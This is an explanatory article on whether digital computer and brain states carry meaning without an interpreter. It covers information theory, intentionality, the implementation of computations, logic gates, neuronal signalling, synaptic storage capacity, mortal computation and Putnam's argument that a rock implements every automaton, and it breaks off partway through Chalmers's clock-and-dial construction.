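# Do computer states mean anything without an interpreter? Digital computers, brains and computer viruses

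## What is meant by information, meaning and an interpreter?

Philosophers of mind and of computing disagree about whether the states of a digital computer mean anything apart from the people who use it. A viewer program turns a file on a disk into a picture on a screen, and an editor shows the same file as a list of numbers. If the file carries a computer virus (a program that copies itself into other files or machines when it runs), a processor that starts at the right place in the file will carry out the bytes there as instructions. Even a single byte can be used in all three ways. The same pattern on the disk, 01000000, gives a dark grey dot in a black-and-white photograph, the number 64 in a list and, on a 32-bit Intel processor, an instruction to add one to a register (a small store inside the chip).

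On one view, a computer's physical states are a picture, numbers or instructions only for someone who interprets them that way. The American philosopher John Searle went further and claimed that whether a machine computes at all is relative to an observer. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, a paper on machine consciousness from Google DeepMind, likewise calls computation a "mapmaker-dependent description". People who hold this view usually say brains are different, because a thought about rain is about rain whether or not anyone inspects the thinker's neurons. Their opponents reply that a processor operates the same way when nobody is watching, and some add that whatever gives a brain state its meaning could also give meaning to a machine state. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) finds Lerchner's claims in earlier work, including Searle's critique of artificial intelligence and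 Alfred Korzybski's distinction between a map and its territory. The dispute continues partly because "information", "intrinsic" and "interpreter" each have more than one use.

### Three senses of "information"

Piccinini and Scarantino (2010) complain in *Information processing, computation, and cognition* that cognitive scientists use "information processing" and "computation" to mean different things, sometimes without noticing. At least three senses of "information" matter for the question of meaning.

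Engineers use a statistical sense, which comes from the American mathematician Claude Shannon. It measures how much uncertainty a message removes, given the messages that a source might have sent. If the possible messages have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information per message, in bits, is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin has two outcomes with probability ½ each, so H = −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives about 0.47 bits per toss because its result is easier to predict, and a coin with two heads gives none. A byte with 256 equally likely values gives log₂ 256 = 8 bits.

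A related quantity, mutual information, measures how much of this information reaches a receiver. Suppose someone reports fair coin tosses over a bad line that switches heads and tails in one report in ten, at random. Each toss produces one bit, but the errors leave the receiver with about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the receiver gets about 0.53 bits per toss.

None of these sums depends on what heads stands for, because Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, first published in 1948, Shannon (1957) wrote that messages often refer to things in the world, but he called these semantic aspects "irrelevant to the engineering problem". He stressed instead that the actual message came from a set of possible ones, because the equipment has to work for any of them.

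A signal has natural information about a source when the two reliably vary together, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*. In many climates a tree adds one growth ring a year, so the number of rings tracks the tree's age, and did so before anyone thought of counting them. The philosopher Paul Grice called this "natural meaning", as when smoke means fire. *An Information Taxonomy* points out that neuroscientists rely on the same notion when they call a cell a detector of edges or of movement.

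Semantic content is what a statement or a belief has. A forester's note that reads "this tree is forty years old" has content, and it can be false. (The encyclopedia also lists thermodynamic entropy, roughly an observer's uncertainty about the microscopic state of a system. It matters a good deal to the physics of computing and has little to do with meaning.)

A signal can carry statistical information without having semantic content. Suppose a lamp in a window is as likely to be on as off. Seeing whether it is lit provides one bit of information. The amount is the same whether two smugglers have agreed that a lit lamp means the road is clear or that it means the road is watched. It is also the same if there are no smugglers and a random switch controls the lamp.

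Natural information falls short for a different reason, which is that it leaves no room for error. In an odd season a tree may grow two rings, or none, so the ring count no longer matches its age. The rings then no longer carry information about its exact age, and any mistake belongs to a forester who records the count as the age. Philosophers call it *misrepresentation* when a state is about something but gets it wrong, and a theory of content has to allow for this. Some theories do base content on natural correlation, but they add something else, usually a function that the correlated state is supposed to serve.

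Content can also exist without correlation. A forester who guesses "forty" without looking at the tree has still said something about its age. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much computer arithmetic does not seem to carry natural meaning.

In a plain greyscale digital photograph of a tree, each byte carries up to eight bits of information in Shannon's sense, and if the camera works properly, the byte's value correlates with the light reflected by the bark. Both facts hold even when nobody is looking at the picture. Neither settles whether the file is *about* the tree independently of the people who made it and look at it.

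### Aboutness, original and derived

Philosophers call this aboutness *intentionality*. The term has no special connection with intending to act. Beliefs, fears and wishes are all *intentional states* because each is about something. The belief that it is raining, for example, is about the weather. An intentional state can also be about something that doesn't exist. Someone who hears a noise at night can be afraid of a burglar even if the noise came from the cat. This makes intentionality unlike ordinary physical relations, such as standing next to someone, which require both things to exist.

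Ink marks are about things too, but they seem to get this from people. The letters g-i-f-t mean a present to an English reader and poison to a German one, and examining the ink will not show which is right. Intentionality, or aboutness, is *derived* when an interpreter or user gives it to a thing. It is *original* when a thing has it without getting it from something else, and the usual example is a thought. If every meaning came from an interpreter whose own thoughts needed interpreting, it would be hard to see where meaning started. This is one reason many philosophers want original intentionality to exist somewhere.

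Philosophers disagree about whether computational states really have content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts their views into three families. Instrumentalists such as Daniel Dennett hold that ascribing content to a system is a useful way to predict and explain it, but that content is not a further real property of its states. Realists hold that content is real, but they disagree about whether a theory could reduce it to facts that don't involve meaning.

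Derived intentionality belongs to a wider class of things that are *observer-relative*, which means they exist only because people treat something in a certain way. Money is the standard example. A banknote has its mass whatever anyone thinks, but it is worth ten pounds only because people accept it as worth ten pounds. Observer-relative facts are still facts, since people can buy lunch with the note.

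The opposite of "observer-relative" is often "intrinsic", which causes trouble. It may mean "not dependent on an interpreter", which is how to take the word below unless the text states otherwise. It may also mean "dependent on nothing outside the system", which is a much stronger condition. A well-known thought experiment, which the encyclopedia retells, pulls the two apart. System A produces a symbol S whenever it meets water, thinks of water or plans to do something with water. System B is a perfect physical copy of A, but it lives among "twater", a liquid that looks and behaves like water and is a different substance. It seems natural to say that A's symbol stands for water and B's for twater. Nobody has interpreted either system, so the difference in content does not come from an interpreter. It does come from the surroundings, since the two systems are alike inside. Anyone who accepts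 the example can call the content of S intrinsic in the weaker sense and must deny that it is intrinsic in the stronger one. (Some philosophers reject it, and count A and B as being in the same computational state.)

The *vehicle* of a representation is the physical state that carries it, and its *content* is what that state represents. A tree's age, for example, can be recorded in ink on a note or as magnetised spots on a disk, which are different vehicles for the same content. People and programs also attach several contents to a single vehicle, such as the byte 01000000.

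*Syntax* covers the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and *semantics* covers what they mean. A child who has learned to write 12 whenever a worksheet shows 7 + 5 is following a rule about shapes. The child can follow it just as well without knowing that the shapes stand for numbers, which is a matter of semantics. Rabern (2017), in *Tree-ring semantics*, applies both concepts to tree rings, which nobody wrote. He takes three basic symbols, for the pith at the centre of the trunk, the rings and the bark, defines a syntax for them, and gives them a semantics of the kind that linguists give for sentences. The rings existed before he described them, and the syntax and semantics are a theorist's tools for doing so. One can fairly ask whether the same is true of the syntax and semantics of a computer.

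### Two kinds of interpreter

In *What Is a Computer?*, Rapaport (2018) writes that if a computer is a set of registers with contents, some of the contents have to count as data, some as program and the rest as irrelevant. He then asks, "Who (or what) does the interpreting?"

The words in his brackets matter because "interpreter" has two meanings. Programmers use it for a program that carries out code written in some language step by step. A processor does the same for machine code. It fetches the byte at an address, its circuits respond to the pattern by adding, copying or jumping to another address, and it fetches the next. Any machine or program that carries out code is an *executing interpreter*. John von Neumann specified one in his 1945 design report, which Rapaport quotes, when he required a device that could follow its instructions to the end "without any need for further intelligent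 human intervention".

An *understanding interpreter* is a mind that assigns a meaning to marks or states, such as a person who sees an oak in the photograph or an engineer who reads a row of voltages as the number 64. Lerchner's "mapmaker" is also an understanding interpreter. He defines it as an active, experiencing agent, and he chose the word because he finds "observer" too passive. His definition therefore ties meaning to consciousness, which the general definition does not require.

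A person can be an interpreter in the sense of executing rules or in the sense of understanding them, and one doesn't require the other. A clerk may look up each incoming form in a rulebook and stamp it as directed without understanding the form or what it is for. A historian may fully understand the same rulebook and never stamp anything.

Confusing an interpreter that executes with one that understands can make a disputed claim seem obviously true. "The file is nothing without an interpreter" is correct if it means that no picture appears until a program decodes the file. It can also mean that the file has no content, or that no computation takes place, until a mind assigns a meaning. That claim is disputed, and the need for a decoding program does not establish it. It is also a mistake to infer that instructions mean something to a processor just because it "interprets" them in the programmer's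 sense. A virus needs an interpreter that executes its code, and the argument over viruses is about whether it also needs one that understands.

### Implementation as a mapping

Mathematically, a program is an abstract object made up of a set of states and a rule for moving from one to the next, while a chip is a piece of silicon. In *The Bit (and Three Other Abstractions)*, Abbott (2019) writes that "symbols are abstract, and computers are physical" and proposes the bit, a two-valued unit that hardware realises, as the bridge between them. Philosophers call the relation between a physical system and the computation it carries out *implementation*, and they usually define it through a *mapping*, a rule that pairs physical states with abstract ones.

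Write p for a physical state of the system and p′ for the state that follows it by the laws of physics. Write A for a state of the abstract computation and A′ for the state that its rule prescribes next. Let f be the mapping. The system implements the step from A to A′ if, when p leads to p′ and A leads to A′,

f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′

Suppose we start from p, let the physics run, and then translate the result with f. We must get the same state, A′, as if we had translated p first and then applied the abstract rule. If we do, the physics matches the rule on that step.

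For example, a lamp may have a single push-button that turns it on if it was off and off if it was on. The abstract computation has two states, 0 and 1, and a rule that swaps them at every step. The function f maps off to 0 and on to 1. If someone presses the button while the lamp is off, the lamp turns on, and the rule takes 0 to 1. Since f(on) = 1, the condition holds. If the bulb has blown, the lamp stays off, so f gives 0 where the rule gives 1, and the condition fails.

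The mapping f normally sends many physical states to one abstract state. The lamp never glows twice at exactly the same brightness, but f maps these slightly different brightnesses to the same state. In Lerchner's example, a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts in a circuit is a real physical event that does not change the computation.

Authors differ over what "leads to" requires. The most permissive version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the simple mapping account, requires only that whenever the system is in a state that f pairs with A, it then goes into one that f pairs with A′. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets a stricter condition for implementing a finite-state automaton, which is a machine with a limited number of states and a fixed table of which state follows which. Being in the first physical state must *cause* the system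 to pass into the second, and this must hold for every line of the table, including lines that never come up on a particular run.

Chalmers and Lerchner also disagree about what f connects. Chalmers's abstract states are purely formal, so 0 and 1 need not stand for anything, and f can map a voltage to 1 without settling whether the 1 is about an oak tree. Lerchner takes the abstract states to be concepts, such as "red", which exist only in the agent who has formed them, and he places f itself in that agent's mind. A mapping in Lerchner's sense therefore already includes an interpreter who understands, while in Chalmers's sense it is a mathematical function, and whether a system satisfies the condition under that function depends on how the system would behave.

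## How do digital computers and brains physically hold information?

Chip designers fix part of the mapping f before a chip exists by specifying which voltages count as 0 and which as 1, because anyone who builds with the chip needs to know this. Neurons have no such specification, so physiologists have to find out by experiment which differences between a neuron's physical states affect what the cell does next.

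### One bit in a logic gate

A logic gate is a small circuit whose output voltage depends on the voltages at its inputs. The simplest gate, an inverter, turns a low input into a high output and a high input into a low one. Texas Instruments sold a family of chips called standard TTL from the 1960s as the 7400 series. The manufacturer guarantees that a low output will be at most 0.4 volts and a high output at least 2.4 volts. A gate responds to an input of 0.8 volts or less as low and to an input of 2.0 volts or more as high. The range between 0.8 and 2.0 volts is a forbidden band, where the manufacturer guarantees nothing about the output.

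The *noise margin* is the difference between the worst voltage that one gate may send and the worst that the next gate will accept:

low: 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 volts

high: 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4 volts

A wire between two TTL gates can therefore pick up to 0.4 volts of interference without changing the bit. The later 74HC family, with a 4.5-volt supply and a light load, tolerates about 1.25 volts.

Suppose an inverter outputs 2.4 volts and interference reduces this to 2.1 volts before it reaches the next inverter. That still counts as high, so the second inverter outputs 0.4 volts or less, as it would have done without the interference. Engineers call this restoring the signal. It works because a gate's output hardly changes while the input stays well inside the high or low range, and changes steeply between them.

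Small errors build up unless the signal is restored along the way. In a chain of amplifiers that each copy their input and add a random error of about 0.01 volts, the typical total error grows with the square root of the number of stages, reaching 0.1 volts after 100 stages and 1 volt after 10,000. A chain of TTL gates with the same errors would pass the bit on correctly, since each gate removes the error before the next one adds its own.

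A voltage that changes from low to high has to cross the forbidden band, and signals that take different routes through a chip arrive at different times. Designers deal with both problems by adding a clock, which sends out a regular pulse. Storage circuits called flip-flops sample their inputs only at each pulse, and the designers leave enough time between pulses for every gate to settle. (A signal from outside, such as a key press, can still change at the very moment of sampling and leave a flip-flop hovering between its two states. Designers make this rare by sampling such signals twice.)

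Computer memory stores bits in several ways. A static memory cell has two inverters in a loop. If the first one's output is high, the second one's output is low, which keeps the first one high as long as the power is on. Dynamic memory stores a bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so a controller reads and rewrites every cell, typically within 64 milliseconds. Flash memory traps charge that stays for years without power. Digital storage needs separate levels, but it can use more than two, and many flash cells store three bits as one of eight levels of charge.

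### Why a program can be copied exactly

To copy a file, a machine reads each stored charge as a 0 or a 1 and then writes a new charge elsewhere. The new charge differs slightly from the old one, but both fall in the range for the same bit. A copy of a copy is therefore as good as the original, whereas each successive copy of a cassette recording has more hiss. If a bit flips by accident, the machine can usually detect the error, and often correct it, using extra check bits.

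Bytes copied exactly to another machine will work there only if its processor responds to them in the same way. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, explains that this depends on the *instruction set architecture*, which specifies all the operations a processor can carry out. Two chips that differ in size, speed and layout can run the same program if both implement the same instruction set. Kleiner treats the instruction set as the boundary between software and hardware.

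A different instruction set can give the same byte a different effect. In the 64-bit mode of later Intel processors, 01000000 is a prefix that modifies the next instruction, and it no longer adds one to a register. Moving a program to a different instruction set requires translating it again from its source code or running it on an emulator, a program that carries out one machine's instructions on another.

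This independence takes energy to maintain. Seth notes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that a digital machine has to correct errors continually so that its 1s remain 1s, and that the energy needed grows quickly as programs and models become more complex.

### One signal in a neuron

The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. Signals from other cells arrive at junctions called synapses, where they open channels in the membrane and shift this voltage a little. These shifts, called *graded potentials*, can have any size within a range. They shrink as they spread through the cell, and add up. If the sum brings the voltage near the start of the axon (the cell's output fibre) to a threshold, often about −55 millivolts, more channels open in a self-reinforcing burst and the cell fires a *spike*, which lasts about a millisecond.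 The axon regenerates the spike as it travels, so it doesn't fade.

A neuron resembles a logic gate in having a threshold and restoring the signal, but the resemblance is incomplete. Zbili and Debanne (2019) argue this in *Past and Future of Analog-Digital Modulation of Synaptic Transmission*, using recordings from squid, sea slugs and mammals. In most types of neuron, the height and width of a spike vary with the cell's recent firing and its voltage just before the spike. In several types of mammalian neuron, making the inside of the cell less negative beforehand strengthens transmission by 30 to 100 per cent. This often happens because the change in voltage disables some of the potassium channels that normally end a spike. The spike then lasts longer and lets more calcium into the end of the axon, which triggers the release of more transmitter, the chemical that carries the signal across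 the synapse.

The effect can also go the other way. At the squid's giant synapse, and in some rat neurons, a more negative voltage before the spike makes the spike taller and the response larger. There are exceptions, such as a large synapse in the auditory brainstem whose spikes keep the same shape even in rapid trains. But in most neurons, part of the graded voltage that a logic gate would discard affects the next cell.

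Transmitter release is also partly random. At many synapses most spikes release no transmitter, and a synapse's strength is the average size of the response it produces. Other chemicals act more slowly and over wider areas. Dopamine, for example, broadens spikes in some neurons of the cortex, according to Zbili and Debanne. Seth points out that nitric oxide passes freely through cell membranes, so it can affect cells that have no synapse with its source. A spike may even do something other than signal. Seth cites a study in which some spikes helped protect the cell against a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds.

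Spikes last only a moment, so lasting memories need something more durable. Most neuroscientists look for it in synaptic strength. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* calls this a hypothesis, which the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb first formalised. It lists supporting experiments, including ones in which researchers found altered synapses in the sea slug *Aplysia* after learning and stronger synapses in the amygdala of mice after fear conditioning. A lasting increase in synaptic strength after certain patterns of activity is called *long-term potentiation*.

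### How many sizes can a synapse have?

Many synapses in the hippocampus and cortex sit on *spines*, small outgrowths of the receiving cell's branches. Spines with larger heads generally have stronger synapses, and *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus* reports the same relation in living animals. Anatomists can therefore estimate a synapse's strength from the volume of the spine's head, which they can measure under an electron microscope.

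*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) used this to estimate how much a synapse can store. The researchers reconstructed a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus, from area CA1, and measured 287 spines. A few axons had made two synapses on the same branch of the same cell. Both synapses in such a pair had been through the same history of signals, so if history sets their size, any difference in size shows how imprecisely it does so. Adding pairs from two more rats brought the total to 17. The typical difference within a pair was small, with a median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.083, while the largest spine heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest.

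Their next step was to ask how many bell curves of this width would fit side by side along the whole range. Some overlap is unavoidable, and they allowed enough for an ideal observer to assign a spine to the right curve 69 per cent of the time. For that threshold a statistical factor z is about 1.015, and

N = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

which gives log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits per synapse. The researchers chose the 69 per cent themselves. They took it from psychophysics, where it is a common threshold in tests of how well people can detect a signal. At 76 per cent, they calculated, there would be about 23 sizes and 4.5 bits. The spines themselves vary continuously, and the 26 curves are the researchers' way of dividing up the range. In a flash cell, by contrast, the manufacturer chooses the eight levels and also builds the circuit that tells them apart.

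Reading out a synapse with this precision would take a long time. Bartol and colleagues worked out how many spikes a cell would have to average before the randomness of release alone fell to 8.3 per cent. If p is the chance that a spike releases transmitter,

n = (1 − p) / (p × 0.083²)

For p = 0.1 this is 1,306 spikes, or nearly 22 minutes at one spike per second. For p = 0.5 it is 145 spikes, or about two and a half minutes.

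The same laboratories later changed the method. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) sorted the spine heads from the same CA1 block from smallest to largest. They started a new bin whenever a head differed from the smallest in the current bin by more than the typical difference within a pair, which they now estimated at 0.12 from ten pairs. This produced 24 bins, with a standard error of 5.4. Shannon's formula gives 4.1 bits for the actual distribution of spines across the bins, and would give 4.59 bits if every bin were equally full.

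The new count is less sensitive to unusual spines. Adding one very large spine from an earlier study raises it from 24 to 25, while the 2015 method would then give 39. The new method still depends on a choice of bin width, although Samavat and colleagues say that it has no free parameters, unlike the earlier method, in which the permitted overlap was a choice. Bins twice as wide would roughly halve the number of sizes, but this would reduce the estimated information by only about one bit.

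Figures for the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, were lower. Bromer, Bartol and colleagues (2018), in *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses*, applied the 2015 method there and found that the number of distinguishable synapse sizes doubled within 30 minutes of potentiation. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2022), in *Regional and LTP-Dependent Variation of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity in Rat Hippocampus*, found a similar doubling by sorting synapses into bins by size.

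| Estimate | Year | Region | Distinguishable sizes | Bits per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartol and colleagues | 2015 | CA1 | 26 | 4.7 |
| Bromer and colleagues | 2018 | Dentate gyrus, control | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Bromer and colleagues | 2018 | Dentate gyrus, potentiated | 12.9 | 3.7 |
| Samavat and colleagues | 2022 | Dentate gyrus, control | 5 | 2 |
| Samavat and colleagues | 2022 | Dentate gyrus, potentiated | 10 | 3 |
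| Samavat and colleagues | 2024 | CA1 | 24 | 4.1 to 4.59 |

The doubling is uncertain. In the 2018 study, potentiation widened the range of sizes, but by the same formula this alone would have raised the count only from 6.5 to about 8.3. The rest of the increase came from a fall in the variation within pairs, from 0.46 to 0.26, which was not statistically significant with ten control pairs and eight potentiated ones. The method also assumes that a shared history produces similar sizes, but in the control tissue, pairs with a shared history were no more alike than spines paired at random, whose median variation was also 0.46.

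In *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022) used a much larger map of mouse visual cortex to measure 1,960 synapses between cells of a single type. The sizes instead fitted a model in which each synapse is in a "small" or "large" state, with continuous variation on top. In 160 cases, one cell had made exactly two synapses on another, often far apart. The two tended to be in the same state, but their continuous variation was unrelated. If shared activity sets the state and the continuous variation is mostly random drift, which the researchers consider possible, these synapses might record little more than one bit each about that activity. The evidence that the sizes formed two separate peaks was modest (p = 0.04), and the peaks disappeared when the researchers included other kinds of cell.

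Counting synapse sizes also measures something different from what a brain can recall. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that only an ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could read all the information that such a count allows. A network has to retrieve it through spikes. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) instead derives approximate formulas for the mutual information between the patterns a model network has stored and its synapses, taken singly, in pairs or in larger groups. Having few sizes need not reduce storage much, since Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, calculated that model neurons with a realistic number of synapses can store about as much with a few discrete strengths as with continuous ones.

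These results are a reason for some caution about estimates of the whole brain's storage capacity. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* repeats an estimate of about 60 terabytes, calculated by multiplying 10¹⁴ synapses by 5 bits each. This is an upper bound, and 5 bits per synapse is close to the estimates for CA1 but well above those for the dentate gyrus.

### Digital, analog or a third kind?

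An analog device works with a quantity that varies continuously, such as the height of mercury in a thermometer. On the evidence so far, one could call a neuron digital because it either fires or doesn't, or analog because its inputs and the size of its effects vary by degree.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar argued in 2013 that neural computation is neither analog nor digital. A train of spikes is not a continuous signal, because spikes are separate events. It is not a string of digits either, because the receiving cell responds mostly to how often and when spikes arrive, which vary by degrees, whereas a string such as 0110 is defined by which digit is in each place. Seth, who discusses Piccinini's later work, describes neural computation as a mixture of continuous and discrete signalling that depends more on its material than the computations of artificial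 neural networks do.

Antoine Danchin and André Fenton regard the mammalian brain as an analog device. They also speculate that writing, which uses discrete symbols, is slowly turning the brain into a kind of digital machine. Their essay appears in the collection *Current thoughts on the brain-computer analogy* (2023), whose editors count them among those who deny that brains are digital computers.

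In the same collection, the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that a computer, whether analog or digital, is something that someone can program. He asks what a brain's program would be and who would write it. He thinks the word "program" becomes a metaphor if the answer is that the brain programs itself by learning or that evolution programs it. His objection would apply even if every neuron were strictly all-or-nothing.

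The view that the brain's signals are a third kind, neither digital nor analog, fits the physiology best, mainly because of timing. A processor running at half the clock speed gets the same result from the same program, since only the order of the steps matters. A neuron adds up graded potentials that fade within milliseconds, so two inputs may make it fire if they arrive together but not if they arrive further apart. This classification describes the signals and leaves Brette's question about programs open.

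### Mortal computation

In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of artificial neural networks, introduced the term *mortal computation* for cases in which what a device has learned cannot be separated from the device. Engineers normally train neural networks by backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and requires an exact description of what every unit does. Hinton proposed an alternative, forward-forward, in which each layer learns to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data. It doesn't require an exact description of the units, so it could train cheap analog hardware whose parts all differ slightly in unknown ways. The resulting connection strengths would suit only that device. In a passage that Kleiner quotes, Hinton writes that such a computation "dies with the hardware". *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), which develops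 the method further, makes the same point about the knowledge in its connection strengths.

Kleiner turns the idea into a definition. A computation is immortal if it consists of operations from some reference set, such as an instruction set, combined in a certain order. Any machine that can perform those operations can run it. A computation is mortal if it has no such reference set. Kleiner notes that Hinton's text may mean only that an outside programmer doesn't know all the details of the hardware, or it may mean that the computation uses physical properties that no ordinary program has.

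The two readings differ on how well a device can be copied. If the details are merely unknown, someone with good enough instruments could measure them and reproduce the device's behaviour on another machine. If the computation depends on properties that programs lack, a digital copy could at best approximate it. Hinton suggested a cruder way to save what a device has learned, which is to train a second device to give the same answers. This method resembles how people pass on knowledge, and it does not produce an exact copy.

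Seth argues that brains use too little energy for immortal computation, which requires constant error correction, so if brains compute at all, their computations are probably mortal. Low energy use suggests this but doesn't prove it, because axons also use energy to regenerate their spikes, and nobody has shown how much error correction a brain's energy supply could support. The stronger evidence is that a person's synapses belong to one particular network of cells, and no known instruction set would let anyone load them into another brain.

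### Chips that cross the line

*Neuromorphic* hardware borrows features from nervous systems, and its circuits can be digital or analog. IBM's 2014 TrueNorth chip communicates by spikes, but its circuits are digital, so engineers can copy its settings exactly to another TrueNorth chip. Other neuromorphic chips use analog circuits, and Seth expects that the more a chip relies on them, the harder it will be to move its functions to different hardware.

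*Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) explains that analog circuits can carry a signal forward through a neural network efficiently, but that storing the results in memory requires converting them to digital form, and the converters take up most of the chip's area and power. Noise also accumulates as the signal moves through the circuit, a problem that gates were designed to avoid. The paper's solution is to use units that, like gates, always output 0 or 1. Each output is random, with a probability that depends on the unit's input, whereas designers of ordinary gates try to eliminate chance. These units reached an accuracy comparable to that of units with continuous outputs.

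Even on a standard digital chip, a circuit can depend on the physical properties of that particular chip. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary procedure to configure field-programmable gate arrays, which are chips whose gates an engineer can reconnect after manufacture. The procedure kept whatever configuration worked best. Seth recounts that some of the successful circuits depended on where their parts lay relative to the chip's power supply, and others on the temperature of the room. Thompson tried to fix the temperature problem by evolving circuits in refrigerators set to different temperatures. An exact copy of the configuration file might not work on another chip.

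The CL1, a device that the Australian company Cortical Labs launched in 2025, combines both kinds of storage. Living human neurons grow on a grid of electrodes and exchange signals with ordinary software. The company can send the software to any number of customers but has no way to copy the connections the neurons have formed.

None of these properties determines whose states have meaning. Thompson's circuits depended on their hardware, but nobody concludes from this that they had thoughts. A mercury thermometer is analog, and its scale may fit only that one glass tube, but the figure 20 beside the mercury stands for a temperature because people marked it there. A state can therefore be analog and tied to its hardware while its meaning is still derived. The opposite argument, that digital and copyable states cannot have original meaning, needs a further premise, for example that meaning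 requires living matter or that a mind has to assign the 0s and 1s.

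## Does every physical object run every program?

A chip's designers fix the mapping f in advance, and f stays the same whatever program the chip runs. The simple mapping account of implementation has no such requirement. It allows any pairing of physical states with abstract ones, including one that someone makes up after watching what the object did. In 1988 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam used this freedom to argue that every ordinary object runs every program of a certain basic kind. If he was right, a laptop running a word processor has no better claim to be computing than a rock does, and saying that either one computes means very little.

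### Putnam's rock

Putnam's argument is about finite-state automata, whose tables list which state follows which. If an automaton takes inputs, the table has a line for every combination of a state and an input, and each line may also give an output. Putnam began with automata that have no inputs, so each state has exactly one successor. For example, an automaton with the table A → B, B → A that starts in A runs A, B, A, B and so on.

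Suppose someone watches a rock from 12:00 to 12:04. Let s1 be the collection of all the exact physical states, down to the last particle, that the rock passes through in the first minute. Let s2, s3 and s4 be the collections for the next three minutes. Putnam argued that an object like this is never in exactly the same state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. The four collections therefore don't overlap. Now define A as "s1 or s3" and B as "s2 or s4", which gives

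f(s1) = A, f(s2) = B, f(s3) = A, f(s4) = B

As the rock goes through states s1, s2, s3 and s4, the automaton goes through A, B, A and B. Each change in the rock's state matches the automaton's rule, so by the simple mapping account the rock has implemented the automaton.

Other automata fit the same four minutes just as well:

| Minute starting | State of the rock | A → B, B → A | A → B, B → C, C → A | A → B, B → B |
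|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A | A | A |
| 12:01 | s2 | B | B | B |
| 12:02 | s3 | A | C | B |
| 12:03 | s4 | B | A | B |

Anyone could add a column for another automaton without looking at the rock again. The same method would work for a run of a million steps, with the time divided into a million slices.

Putnam was attacking a theory he had helped to found. According to *From Maps to Metabolism*, he was the first to argue that a creature's psychological states are computational states, which could occur in many different materials. Many people who accept this also think that running the right computation is enough for having a mind. But Shagrir points out in *computation implementation cognition* that Putnam's later argument implies that a rock runs the same computations as a person. If so, either the rock has a mind too or running the right computation is not enough for having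 one.

A rock cannot implement an automaton with inputs and outputs unless it has suitable inputs and outputs itself. Putnam accepted this, but he claimed that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that shares them. Chalmers gives the example of two automata, one that outputs 0 whatever number it receives and another that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 in either case. They have the same inputs and outputs, so by Putnam's argument any system that implements one implements the other. A system's internal workings would then make no difference to what it computes.

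In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him. He said it was running WordStar, a popular word processor at the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same formal structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs. Searle gave no proof like Putnam's, and he thought a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, for example by requiring causal relations between program states or the ability to program and control the machine. His deeper objection was that syntax is not intrinsic to physics, which he thought would remain true even under a tighter definition.

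### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects that the rock's being in A does not reliably bring about B. He does not rely on another possible complaint, that "s1 or s3" is not a proper physical state because its members have nothing in common except the label A. He sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support this complaint. Mappings for ordinary chips also group many different physical states under one label.

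Suppose the sun had come out at 12:01 and warmed the rock a little. Its exact states in the second minute would not have belonged to s2, which contains only the states that the rock actually went through. The rock would have been in A without going on to B, whereas the push-button lamp switches on whether or not the sun is out. Putnam argued that a being with perfect knowledge of mathematics and the laws of nature could predict the second minute from the first. But this being would also need to know what the surroundings do during the second minute, and Chalmers replies that this comes close to giving it the answer.

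Chalmers's condition also covers lines of the table that a run never uses. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, with the lines C → D and D → C. If it starts in A, it never reaches them. A machine that implements the whole table would go from C to D if someone started it in C. But Putnam's mapping pairs no state of the rock with C, so "whenever the rock is in C, it goes to D" is true only because the rock is never in C. Putnam has matched what Chalmers calls a *trace*, the list of states the automaton goes through on one run, and many different automata can produce the same trace.

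The difference is clearest when there are inputs. The automaton for the push-button lamp changes state after a press and otherwise stays as it is. Suppose someone taps the rock lightly at the end of each of the first three minutes, and each tap counts as a press. The automaton runs A, B, A, B, and the rock matches it as before. If the person had skipped the second tap, the automaton would have stayed in B for the third minute. The rock would not have followed the table, because it would either have gone into s3 anyway, which the mapping counts as A, or have gone into some new state that the mapping does not cover.

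### What Chalmers concedes

Chalmers then tried to repair Putnam's construction, and he partly succeeded. Suppose an object contains a *clock*, a part that runs through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. Write [2, 1] for the state with the clock at 2 and the dial at 1. With the dial at 1, let the odd clock states count as A and the even ones as B. With the dial at 2, let the odd clock states count as C and the even ones as D:

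[1, 1] = A, [2, 1] = B, [3, 1] = A, [4, 1] = B

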